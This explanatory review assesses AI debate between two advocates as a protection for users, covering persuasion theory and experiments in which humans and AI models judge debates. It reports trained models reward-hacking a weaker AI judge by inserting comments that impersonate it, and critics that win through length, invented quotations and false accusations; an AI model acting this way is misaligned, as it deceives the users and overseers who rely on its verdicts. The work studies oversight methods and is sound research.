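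Several parties can still leave a listener misinformed if they all benefit from withholding the same fact. Two companies with rival sleep supplements will each explain why the other's is worse, but neither gains by showing that such supplements rarely help, so a naive listener may buy one. A yes-or-no debate can have similar gaps. If the proposition is that the supplement improves sleep, neither advocate gains by mentioning that bad sleep can be a symptom of sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder that the user should see a doctor about. Opposed interests also don't help if neither advocate has the decisive evidence.

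Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, studied advocates who don't yet know the facts and choose what to find out. An advocate can decide what kind of trial to run but can't hide the result, and the listener updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their earlier example of a prosecutor and a judge showed what a single persuader can do in this setting, and the same numbers fit the supplement. Suppose the user thinks there is a 30% chance that the supplement works and will buy it if the chance reaches 50%. The seller's best move is to run a trial that always comes out positive if the supplement works and comes out positive three times in seven if it doesn't. The trial is then positive 60% of the time, and a positive result raises the user's belief to exactly 50%, so the user buys 60% of the time without being told anything false.

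If the seller has an opponent who argues against the purchase, the opponent can run a further trial when the user is at 50%. This trial has about a 2% chance of proving that the supplement works and otherwise lowers the user's belief to 49%, so the chance of a sale drops from certainty to about 2%. The seller can respond with a trial that usually brings the user back to 50%, and the opponent can respond to that one. At any belief short of certainty, one side gains from another trial, so the trials stop only when the user knows the truth.

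That result depends on the user buying only once their belief passes a threshold. If each advocate's reward rose in proportion to the user's belief, neither would have a reason to investigate, because someone who updates correctly can't expect new evidence to move their belief in a particular direction, so neither advocate would gain on average from any trial. Advocates would still want to show favourable evidence they already had, but developers who reward advocates according to a judge's confidence may give them no reason to look for more. Gentzkow and Kamenica also found that each advocate must be free to add to whatever the others reveal. Without that freedom, competition can leave the listener knowing less than if the advocates had colluded. Unlike Milgrom and Roberts's naive listener, the listener in their model always weighs the evidence correctly.

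### How a short chat measures up

Of these conditions, optimal play is the hardest to meet in a short chat. The advocates in a consumer product would probably be general-purpose models instructed to take sides, and each might write four replies. Halving a million steps four times would still leave 62,500. A better design would let an advocate attach its full working and let its opponent point to a single line, so that the user read only that line. Even then, the opponent might miss the flaw. Irving and colleagues hoped that play close to optimal would also be honest, but admitted that they had no solid argument for this.

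Some of the guarantees hold only on average. The soundness of prover-estimator debate (its protection against a false claim) is an average over many questions, so a user's single question may be an exception. Li and colleagues' protection applies to every question but relies on repeated challenges. In the example with two-thirds of the papers, a user who saw only one challenge might have a 1 in 4 chance of seeing the lie exposed. Software could run the other challenges without showing them to the user, but then the user would be trusting the software's checks more than their own judgement of a debate.

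The theorems also hold only if the judge gets the last step right. Counting the score in Go is easy, but a supplement debate might come down to whether a trial that lost a fifth of its participants still counts as evidence, and most users couldn't say. Irving and colleagues hoped that people could check simple logical inferences even when they didn't know the words in them, but were unsure whether people do this well. The judge also has to accept that one refuted step defeats an argument built on it. Irving and colleagues worried that a person might go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown that a different point was misleading. Judges may also be biased towards polished presentation. When a commenter on the 2025 post asked about systematic bias in human judgement, Irving agreed that it could break the method before the debate rules came into play.

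Both lines of theory need evidence that advocates can't fake. Irving and colleagues observed that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. They met the requirement for reliable evidence in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which an honest and a dishonest system took turns choosing which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When the two systems chose the pixels, it reached 88.9% if the dishonest system had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if that system could change its answer.

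In a chat, by contrast, an advocate can misreport a trial, and a rushed user may not open the link. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments barely noticed when their partner made things up. A product could automatically check that each quotation appears in the source, which would bring chats closer to the pixel game. That check wouldn't reveal whether the researchers had run the trial honestly. A product could also make advocates define their terms at the start, such as how many minutes count as an improvement in sleep, so that a dishonest advocate couldn't change the definitions later.

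Whether the advocates' interests conflict depends on their training as well as on the answers they are assigned. The prover-estimator proof requires the two sides to know the same things, which is simplest to arrange by using copies of one model. Irving and colleagues also suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal computations, which would make deliberate lies easy to notice, even if still hard to refute. But if the supplement's seller runs both copies, it can train them to argue vigorously about dosage and never mention a safety recall. Neither advocate would then prefer the user to know about the recall, and naive listeners would lose the protection Milgrom and Roberts describe.

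## Experiments in which non-experts judge AI debates

Proofs about debate assume that the judge gets the last step right, and only experiments can show how often real people do. In most of these experiments, researchers pick a question with a known answer, assign one advocate to argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and count how often judges choose correctly. They compare this accuracy with that of judges who have no help or who hear from only one assigned advocate, a setup called consultancy.

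### Early experiments with long texts

The first results came from two experiments that Parrish and colleagues ran in 2022, using hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. People who knew the passage wrote a case for the right answer and a case for a wrong one, and judges who hadn't read it in full chose between them. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and adding a second round, with counter-arguments, didn't help either. Short extracts from the passage did help, so the judges seem to have needed evidence more than arguments.

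Michael and colleagues then ran longer, interactive debates, in which university debaters argued about stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. They could keep asking questions for as long as they liked, with a small penalty per turn, so the researchers interpreted the result as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. Being able to keep asking also weakens the objection that the comparison is flawed because a dishonest consultant can refuse to answer. The researchers attributed most of the remaining errors after debates to careless mistakes by judges and debaters. They also wished they had collected more data for the main comparison.

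In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges who couldn't read the text were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after a debate between the most persuasive models. The researchers made the models more persuasive without retraining them, either by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge model rated highest, or by having a model criticise and rewrite its own draft.

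Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. For someone worried about a persuasive chatbot, this is the most encouraging of the early findings. However, both debaters in a pair improved together, so the finding doesn't cover a skilled liar facing a weak opponent.

### What the hidden text contributes

The debaters in these studies could read material the judge couldn't, so the debates served partly to give the judge evidence. Suppose the question is why a character left home, and page nine of the story mentions that she owed money. The debater arguing for the right answer quotes page nine. The judge needs little skill to use that quotation, and a search tool that found the page would have worked as well.

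Much of the gain that Khan and colleagues measured may have come this way. Consultancy alone raised accuracy from 60% to 78%, and adding an opponent raised it another 10 points, so roughly two-thirds of the 28-point gain came without an opponent. A judge who always believed the consultant would have been right only half the time, so the judges must have learned something from the material the consultant quoted or from how it handled their questions.

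Retrieving evidence is useful, but a single honest assistant could do it too. The argument for a second advocate therefore depends on the extra 10 points, and on cases where there is no missing evidence to retrieve because the user and both advocates can all read the trial, but they disagree about whether its flaws matter.

The evidence for debate is less favourable when the advocates have no private information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that, in these cases, debate does not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. It also cites a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Khan and colleagues accepted that access to information is only one way future models may be stronger than the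 people who supervise them.

Also unlike these judges, everyday users often already have opinions on the topic being debated. Many people have a view on vaccines, for example, while few have one about a story they haven't read. Two larger experiments recruited people with prior beliefs.

### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones as judges. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had relevant sources to cite.

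Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Two advocates then argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them in each round. Finally, the judge answered again, gave a new rating and wrote a justification. The consultancy sessions also had three rounds. A session took about 11 minutes on average, and the researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

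| Judges | Debate: % right before and after | Consultancy: % right before and after | Debate's lead at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy, in which a single advocate argues to the judge, lowered accuracy by 7.5 points among mainstream judges and raised it by 5 points among sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues describe debate as most beneficial for people with mainstream beliefs, but this is true only in comparison with consultancy.

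Debate's lead over consultancy among sceptical judges could be chance (p = 0.2). More than half of it, 2.7 points, was there from the start, because these judges happened to begin the debate sessions with better answers than they gave at the start of consultancy. The researchers also found no clear evidence that debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs (p = 0.13).

The two groups began within a few points of each other, so scepticism had done little to mislead people about these particular claims. Someone can doubt official advice on COVID-19 and still know that a surgical mask filters better than a homemade one. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether debate helps opinionated people judge detailed claims than of whether it can correct a mistaken outlook.

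The final version of the study, which Rahman and colleagues published at NeurIPS, adds a climate study with human judges. Across the two subjects, they report that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was probably 4. The final accuracy of 70.1% and the separate leads for mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19 are unchanged from the earlier version.

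**Debate mostly protected correct answers.** Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptical judges, the pattern of changes did not differ reliably between the two formats.

Consultancy was most harmful when the consultant argued against a judge who was right. After a single conversation with GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, only 49.3% of those judges kept their correct answer, and among mainstream judges only 39.5% did. Some of the truth's advantage remained without an opponent, since 74.7% of judges who were wrong switched when the consultant argued for the right answer.

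Debate had no comparable advantage in correcting people who began with the wrong answer. Judges with low initial confidence corrected themselves in 61.5% of debates and 53.6% of consultancies. Among judges whose initial confidence was 70 or above, 33.3% corrected themselves after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy. None of these differences was statistically significant. When an assistant is pushing a falsehood, the most important protection is helping users keep their correct beliefs, but users who already hold the false belief may benefit no more from two advocates than from one.

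**Judges were still overconfident.** Rahman and colleagues compared the judges' confidence with their accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true. A perfect score is zero, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than if they had always said 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse. In both formats, judges were most overconfident when they rated their confidence above 80.

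Mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer also became more confident. Their confidence rose by about 20 points after consultancy, which has no opposing advocate, and by about 10 points after a debate.

The advocates argued mainly from evidence. AI raters found that the advocates relied on conflicting evidence for about two-thirds of claims and rarely used emotional appeals or tried to build rapport. This may be part of why debate worked, but it also limits how far the result applies to systems trained to win by any means. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, all in the United States, so they provide less independent information than 896 sessions with different people would.

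### Judges with mistaken general beliefs

Carro and colleagues designed their questions so that a mistaken general belief would lead to a wrong answer. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). For each topic they wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to think that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

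The experiment had 507 participants, also from Prolific, of whom about half held the true general belief and half the false one. Both advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and argued from the model's own knowledge, without a private text. Each wrote three turns of up to 100 words. They wrote simultaneously because earlier research by some of the same authors found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The word limit prevented either side from winning by length, one of the features Liu and colleagues used to sway verdicts.

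Participants chose between the two statements, rated their confidence, read a debate, and chose again. Each saw only one debate, whereas the judges in the COVID-19 study saw several. Other participants went through consultancy or took part in the variations shown below. The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants did | % right before | % right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
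| Heard a single advocate | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Read a debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 0.118 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 1.0 |

Different starting points may explain part of the gap between the 16-point gain in the second row and the 7-point gain Rahman and colleagues measured. The judges of COVID-19 claims began at 63%, while these participants began at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The other four groups all began between 50% and 52%, so the debate group's low start may have been partly bad luck. The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. If all 92 participants had guessed at random the second time, about 46 would have been right, so as many as 8 of the 15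 additional right answers might reflect the low start. People tend to stick to their first answer, so this calculation overstates the effect of luck, but some allowance for it is necessary.

Three of the groups answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Based on the percentages, 157 of their 324 members were right beforehand and 190 afterwards. This combined rise, from 48% to 59%, is smaller than the headline figure, but it is a steadier estimate because it comes from more than three times as many people.

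**The comparison with a single advocate is less certain.** Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and that consultancy, in which people hear a single advocate, doesn't. They base this on two separate tests. Accuracy changed significantly among people who read a debate but not among people who heard a single advocate. This does not establish that the two groups differ, which would take a direct comparison between them. Carro and colleagues describe using such tests across protocols, but the result they give for people in their main account compares the two debate conditions with each other.

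By a rough calculation from the percentages, 53 of the 92 people who read the debate ended with the right answer, against 39 of 80 after consultancy. The lead is 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit and also with none. This calculation ignores the groups' different starting points, which favour debate if gains are compared instead of final scores.

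The lead is close to the 10 points that Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues each found in earlier comparisons, and this may still be more than coincidence. The four experiments used different questions and different debaters. If the lead over a consultant who is wrong half the time is about 10 points, an experiment with 80 or 90 people in each group is too small to detect it reliably.

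**Transfer to related questions is unproven.** A debate would be more useful if it corrected the belief behind an answer as well as the answer. To test whether debates do this, Carro and colleagues had some participants read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. After the debate about 1970s policy, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or only a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that commercial supersonic aircraft existed should find the second question easier.

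These participants were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the score was not reliably better than guessing, with a confidence interval from 49% to 67%, and the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. These intervals are too wide to distinguish full transfer from none.

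**Voting helped a little, but discussion did not.** Carro and colleagues also combined individual answers into group votes. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

Most of that improvement of nearly 20 points came from the debate. Voting exaggerates whatever tendency a group already has, so it lowers the starting score of a group that begins below 50% and raises its final score if the debate has taken it above 50%. For example, if three people err independently, their majority is right only 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time, and about 61% of the time when each is right 57.6% of the time. The fairer comparison is with individuals after the debate, who were right 61.3% of the time, so voting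 added between one and four points.

When participants met in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy hardly changed. It was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. When people had a discussion with two AI models, each assigned to argue for one of the statements, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. A chatbot company could pool the verdicts of many users who had asked the same question, but a user who followed the pooled verdict would be trusting the other users more than the debate.

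**People's confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right.** Judgements made with confidence of 85 or higher were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements reached that level. People who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain about four points more from debate, but that difference could be due to chance.

### AI models as judges

Researchers often use weaker AI models in place of human judges because the models are cheap and can judge thousands of debates. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates and found no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

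These judges were already right 85% of the time before the debate, so they had little to gain from it and much to lose from a capable advocate for the wrong answer. The human judges began near 50%, so they had as much room to improve as to get worse. How much users stand to gain or lose also depends on where they start, and they may be well informed about some of the questions they ask and ignorant about others.

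To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers instructed the models to hold the true or the false general belief about a topic. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. After consultancy, in which a single advocate argues, it moved away from that belief. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates when given the false belief.

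Panels of AI judges did no better. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority switched sides far more often than judges in the majority, and they switched more often when they were correct than when they were incorrect. The researchers suggest that this may be evidence against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they also acknowledge that the models may have held the false beliefs more firmly. In mixed panels of different models the pattern reversed, and seven-member mixed panels gained about six points from discussion. Adding more judges of the same model made no reliable difference.

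Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges. Copies of GPT-4o that imitated the participants, based on their demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. The advocates in those debates also had information about the person each judge was imitating and could tailor their arguments. Without that information, accuracy was 77.3%, so tailoring by both sides didn't visibly reduce it. This is weak reassurance about the danger Liu and colleagues described, because real users might respond differently to arguments tailored to them. The copies agreed with the actual participants on only about two-thirds of debate verdicts, and random guessing would have agreed on half.

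AI judges are therefore poor predictors of how a particular person will respond to a debate. The results are also evidence against a product design in which a cheaper model watches the two advocates and tells the user who won.

### What the tasks leave out

No participant in the two larger experiments had relied on one of the advocates for months. In the forum scenario, the politician trusts the AI adviser because of its long record of good service, which a second advocate would lack at first. To test the effect of this difference, an experiment would need people to use one assistant for some time and then hear an unfamiliar one contradict it. Familiarity might also help users, who could learn from experience which assistant tends to exaggerate. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had months of practice, which may be part of why they reached 84%.

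The participants also had nothing at stake in their verdicts. Someone who wrongly decides that supersonic aircraft never existed loses nothing by admitting the mistake, whereas a parent who has refused to vaccinate a child has a reason to defend the decision. The judges with firm opinions on COVID-19 claims come closest to the parent's situation. Two-thirds of those who were confident and wrong before a debate were still wrong after it.

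Every question in these experiments had a right answer, which researchers need to calculate accuracy, so the results don't extend to moral questions or to how to divide a health budget. For those questions, researchers could measure other things, such as whether users can state the opposing argument fairly or whether their view fits their own values better after the debate. A debate might improve both without changing anyone's conclusion.

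Finally, participants gave their second answers right after the exchange. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the effect of a single conversation had mostly worn off months later, and gains in accuracy may fade too. A person might also forget the verdict but remember that the trial had no placebo group, which would help them judge claims about the next supplement. Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by retesting the same people months later on both the original claim and a new one whose evidence has the same flaw.

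## When judges follow the better-presented side

In the debates about COVID-19 and little-known technologies, both advocates followed the same instructions, so neither had a planned advantage in presentation. In an October 2026 experiment, Liu and colleagues at Brown University deliberately gave one side that advantage. The experiment is the sceptics' main evidence that listeners follow style as well as truth.

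### The detective debates

The researchers chose four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI advocate accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had blamed most. In one story, a guest steals a diamond necklace at a cocktail party. The thief is a woman whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets.

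Each of the 369 paid participants read one debate, but not the story it was about. In six speeches, the advocates took turns to set out the facts, make an accusation and reply. They could interpret the facts differently but could not invent any. Participants then picked the side they believed and earned an extra 50 cents if they were right.

For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 altered versions. In each altered version, they rewrote one side's accusation and reply to exploit a known bias in human judgement and left the other side's speeches unchanged. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect.

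| Alteration | What the altered side did | Shift toward it (points) | 95% interval | Judges who identified the altered side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its later arguments around facts from its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning that sounded valid | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
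| Verbosity | Made its case at greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
| All four | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 30% |

The combined shift is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). No single kind of alteration had a statistically significant effect, since only 72 to 76 people judged each one. The data also don't show that any kind worked better than another. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but the longer speeches also contained another supporting reason, which may explain part of the gain.

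The 8.6-point shift is half the difference between the first speaker's share of verdicts when the alterations were on its side (66.9%) and when they were on its opponent's (49.7%). The plain debates fit this pattern poorly, because the first speaker won 70.8% of them, more than it won even when the alterations were on its side. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this may be chance, but it means that the evidence for the effect comes mostly from comparing altered debates with one another.

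Overall, judges named the culprit about 51% of the time in both plain and altered debates, because the alterations helped the true side as often as the false one. By a rough calculation from the published figures, judges were right about 60% of the time when the culprit's accuser had the altered speeches and about 43% when the other side did.

Accuracy of 51% is also close to chance, so even the plain debates did not reliably lead people to the culprit. The researchers had picked the rival suspects because these suspects misled readers, and didn't ask participants for a verdict before the debate. The debates may therefore have helped people who would otherwise have done worse than chance.

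**Few judges could tell which side was using the rhetoric.** After giving a verdict, 55% of those who had read an altered debate reported noticing bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. The 30% who correctly identified the altered side chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that people who recognise bias may discount the argument. Judges may instead have been more willing to call a side biased because they had just rejected it.

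Judges who identified which side used the rhetoric were no better at finding the culprit than those who did not (52% against 51%). This follows from the design, in which the true side used the rhetoric half the time. Distrusting the more polished advocate protects users only if dishonest advocates are more polished than honest ones.

Judges who were familiar with the particular bias followed it as often as those who weren't, and experience of judging debates did not consistently protect against it. Even judges who gave their confidence one of the two highest ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time, whereas the most confident participants in the human experiment by Carro and colleagues were right 75% of the time.

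Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway people even when the other side can respond. But they altered one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the replies addressed the plain version of the case. The opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or tell the judge that four paragraphs of jargon contained one small point. This design isolates the effect of style, but it removes the live rebuttal that supporters of debate rely on most. An opponent able to respond to the altered speeches might have reduced the effect or copied the rhetoric.

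Screening the debates probably made the shift larger. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers showed each altered debate to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the altered side and none changed it the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The result therefore applies to rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge. A company that wanted to persuade its users could screen arguments the same way, so the estimate is more relevant to deliberate persuasion than to an advocate that happens to be wordy.

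The 95% interval reflects variation among participants. With only four stories, it gives little information about how much the shift would differ with other stories, or with questions about health or politics.

### How the shift compares with debate's benefits

The 8.6-point shift is similar in size to some of the benefits other researchers found. Accuracy rose by about 7 points after a debate in Rahman and colleagues' experiment and by 16 points in Carro and colleagues', and debate beat consultancy by about 10 points in several studies. If rhetoric takes away 8.6 points, it might seem to cancel most of what debate adds.

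The shift can't be subtracted from the benefits, because the benefits are changes in how often judges were right, while the shift is a change in how often they chose the altered side. The shift lowers accuracy only if the false side uses the rhetoric and the true side doesn't. In that case, accuracy might fall by roughly 8.6 points compared with a plain debate. If both sides use it, the effects might cancel out.

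The tasks also differ. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a debater could sometimes settle the question by quoting a passage the judge couldn't otherwise see. The people who judged the detective debates couldn't see the story either, but the two sides worked from the same facts and disagreed about what they meant. An advocate's style may matter more when no quotation can settle the question.

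A fairer comparison of debates and single-advocate conversations would use the same questions and rhetoric in both, and ask judges for their verdicts before and after. A lone advocate can also pad its case, and with no opponent to present the other side, judges' verdicts could shift more than in a debate.

### Who speaks first

Judges found the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference was larger in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial effect of speaking order.

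The true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Among participants who explained their verdicts, 72% and 66% were right about the stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% were right about the stories where it spoke second. People may have followed the first speaker, or the second pair of stories may have been harder. To find out, researchers would have to run the same story in both orders.

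AI judges, by contrast, seem to favour the second speaker. When the six AI models judged the four plain debates, they chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. That sample is small, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found the same preference in a larger one in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. Four language models debated 145 questions without agreed answers, such as moral dilemmas, in front of a weaker AI model. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models.

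In the detective debates, people favoured the first speaker overall, even though the second speaker had the last word. A developer who used AI judges to tune the order of speeches could therefore bias debates in the wrong direction for human users.

### Advocates that learn what wins

Liu and colleagues told their models which style to use, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model would pick up such habits in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that it would. The group, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI model as the judge, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving more problems.

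Without an opponent, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, a second copy of the model, called the critic, argued that each solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its solution and the critic's was the share against, so the critic was an advocate despite its name. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with the critic than without it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and did not collapse afterwards. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the checker.

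This is good news for debate as a training method, but the critic's behaviour is more worrying for users. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues, who then set limits of 50 to 150 words, think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack them anyway, since agreeing earned them nothing.

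The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations and falsely claim, in bold type and capitals, that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Debate still worked better than having no critic, and letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level debate had reached with the stronger judge. But the solver used its reply to make accusations in capitals, so the extra speech improved the verdicts without making either side more honest.

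A rushed user resembles the weakened judge in some ways, though a person might be harder to fool with an invented quotation. Mathematics also has definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect that an AI judge would find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

They had less success training an honest critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its only task. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

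Other recent results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made the solver more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and abstract puzzles without training them. The critic improved a weak judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and didn't help in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so skill at arguing was not enough.

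In a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, models won more often when they argued for the position they already held. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the models may have won because the judge shared their views. The judge chose the same position in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whoever was arguing. When another AI model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and better supported.

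### Aids for the judge

Liu and colleagues didn't test the checklists they suggest. Even if checklists made verdicts more consistent, as they have among court judges, the verdicts could still be wrong. If all the debate judges prefer longer speeches, a checklist could lead them to agree on the advocate with the longer speech.

Telling people to look for physical evidence has weak support. Participants who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others, but nobody had told them to look for it. The pattern comes mostly from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, against 4 of the 16 who didn't. In the story about a missing quarterback, those who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all the stories, people who relied on physical evidence sided with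 the altered advocate 69% of the time, so relying on it did not protect them from the advocate's style.

Researchers have tested panels of judges, though not against deliberate rhetoric. In the human experiment by Carro and colleagues, majority votes scored only a few points higher than individual judges after a debate. Voting amplifies a group's existing tendency, so it could make matters worse if most judges favoured the style of the advocate for the false side. A panel would help only if its members were prone to different errors.

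Researchers often balance the speaking order in experiments, and those who ran the technology debates prepared each one in both orders. This stops the order from favouring one side across a large group, but each user still reads one of the speeches first. A product could place the speeches side by side, or ask for a verdict after showing them in each order. None of these experiments tested whether either design would help a person decide.

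Word limits have the most direct evidence, since they stopped the critic from winning through length, but the judge was an AI. An honest advocate may also need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

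## Two advocates compared with one accurate assistant

In the experiments with human judges, debate beat plain consultancy by about 10 points, but the lone advocate in plain consultancy is wrong half the time. A real assistant may be right far more often, so this comparison may overstate debate's advantage. Published results can be used to estimate by how much.

### How accurate the assistant has to be

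Rahman and colleagues reported how judges in their COVID-19 experiment did after hearing a lone advocate for the truth and after hearing one for a falsehood. They also reported results separately for judges who had started with the right answer and those who hadn't.

| Lone advocate argued for | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
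| The truth | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| A falsehood | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| A falsehood | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

The paper does not include the rest of this calculation. Across all sessions, judges ended with the right answer 84% of the time when the advocate argued for the truth (183 of 218) and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood (86 of 230). After a debate they were right 70% of the time. If an assistant is right in a share *p* of cases, its users should be right about 84*p* + 37(1 − *p*) percent of the time, which matches the debate result when *p* is about 0.70. An assistant that was right more often than that would have done better than the debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would have left its users right 79% of the time.

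The break-even figure is a rough estimate. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 58% to 83%, and the true range is wider because the same 68 people each judged many claims. The figure also differs between the two groups of judges, at about 74% for those with mainstream beliefs and 63% for sceptics.

The extrapolation makes three further assumptions. The first is that people would respond to a usually reliable assistant as these judges responded to an advocate with a randomly assigned side. They might trust it more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. But even if they copied every answer, they would be as accurate as the assistant, so the break-even point would still be 70%. The second assumption is that the assistant's mistakes fall on questions no harder than the rest, and the third is that debate would still produce 70% accuracy on the questions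 people actually ask.

### What the average hides

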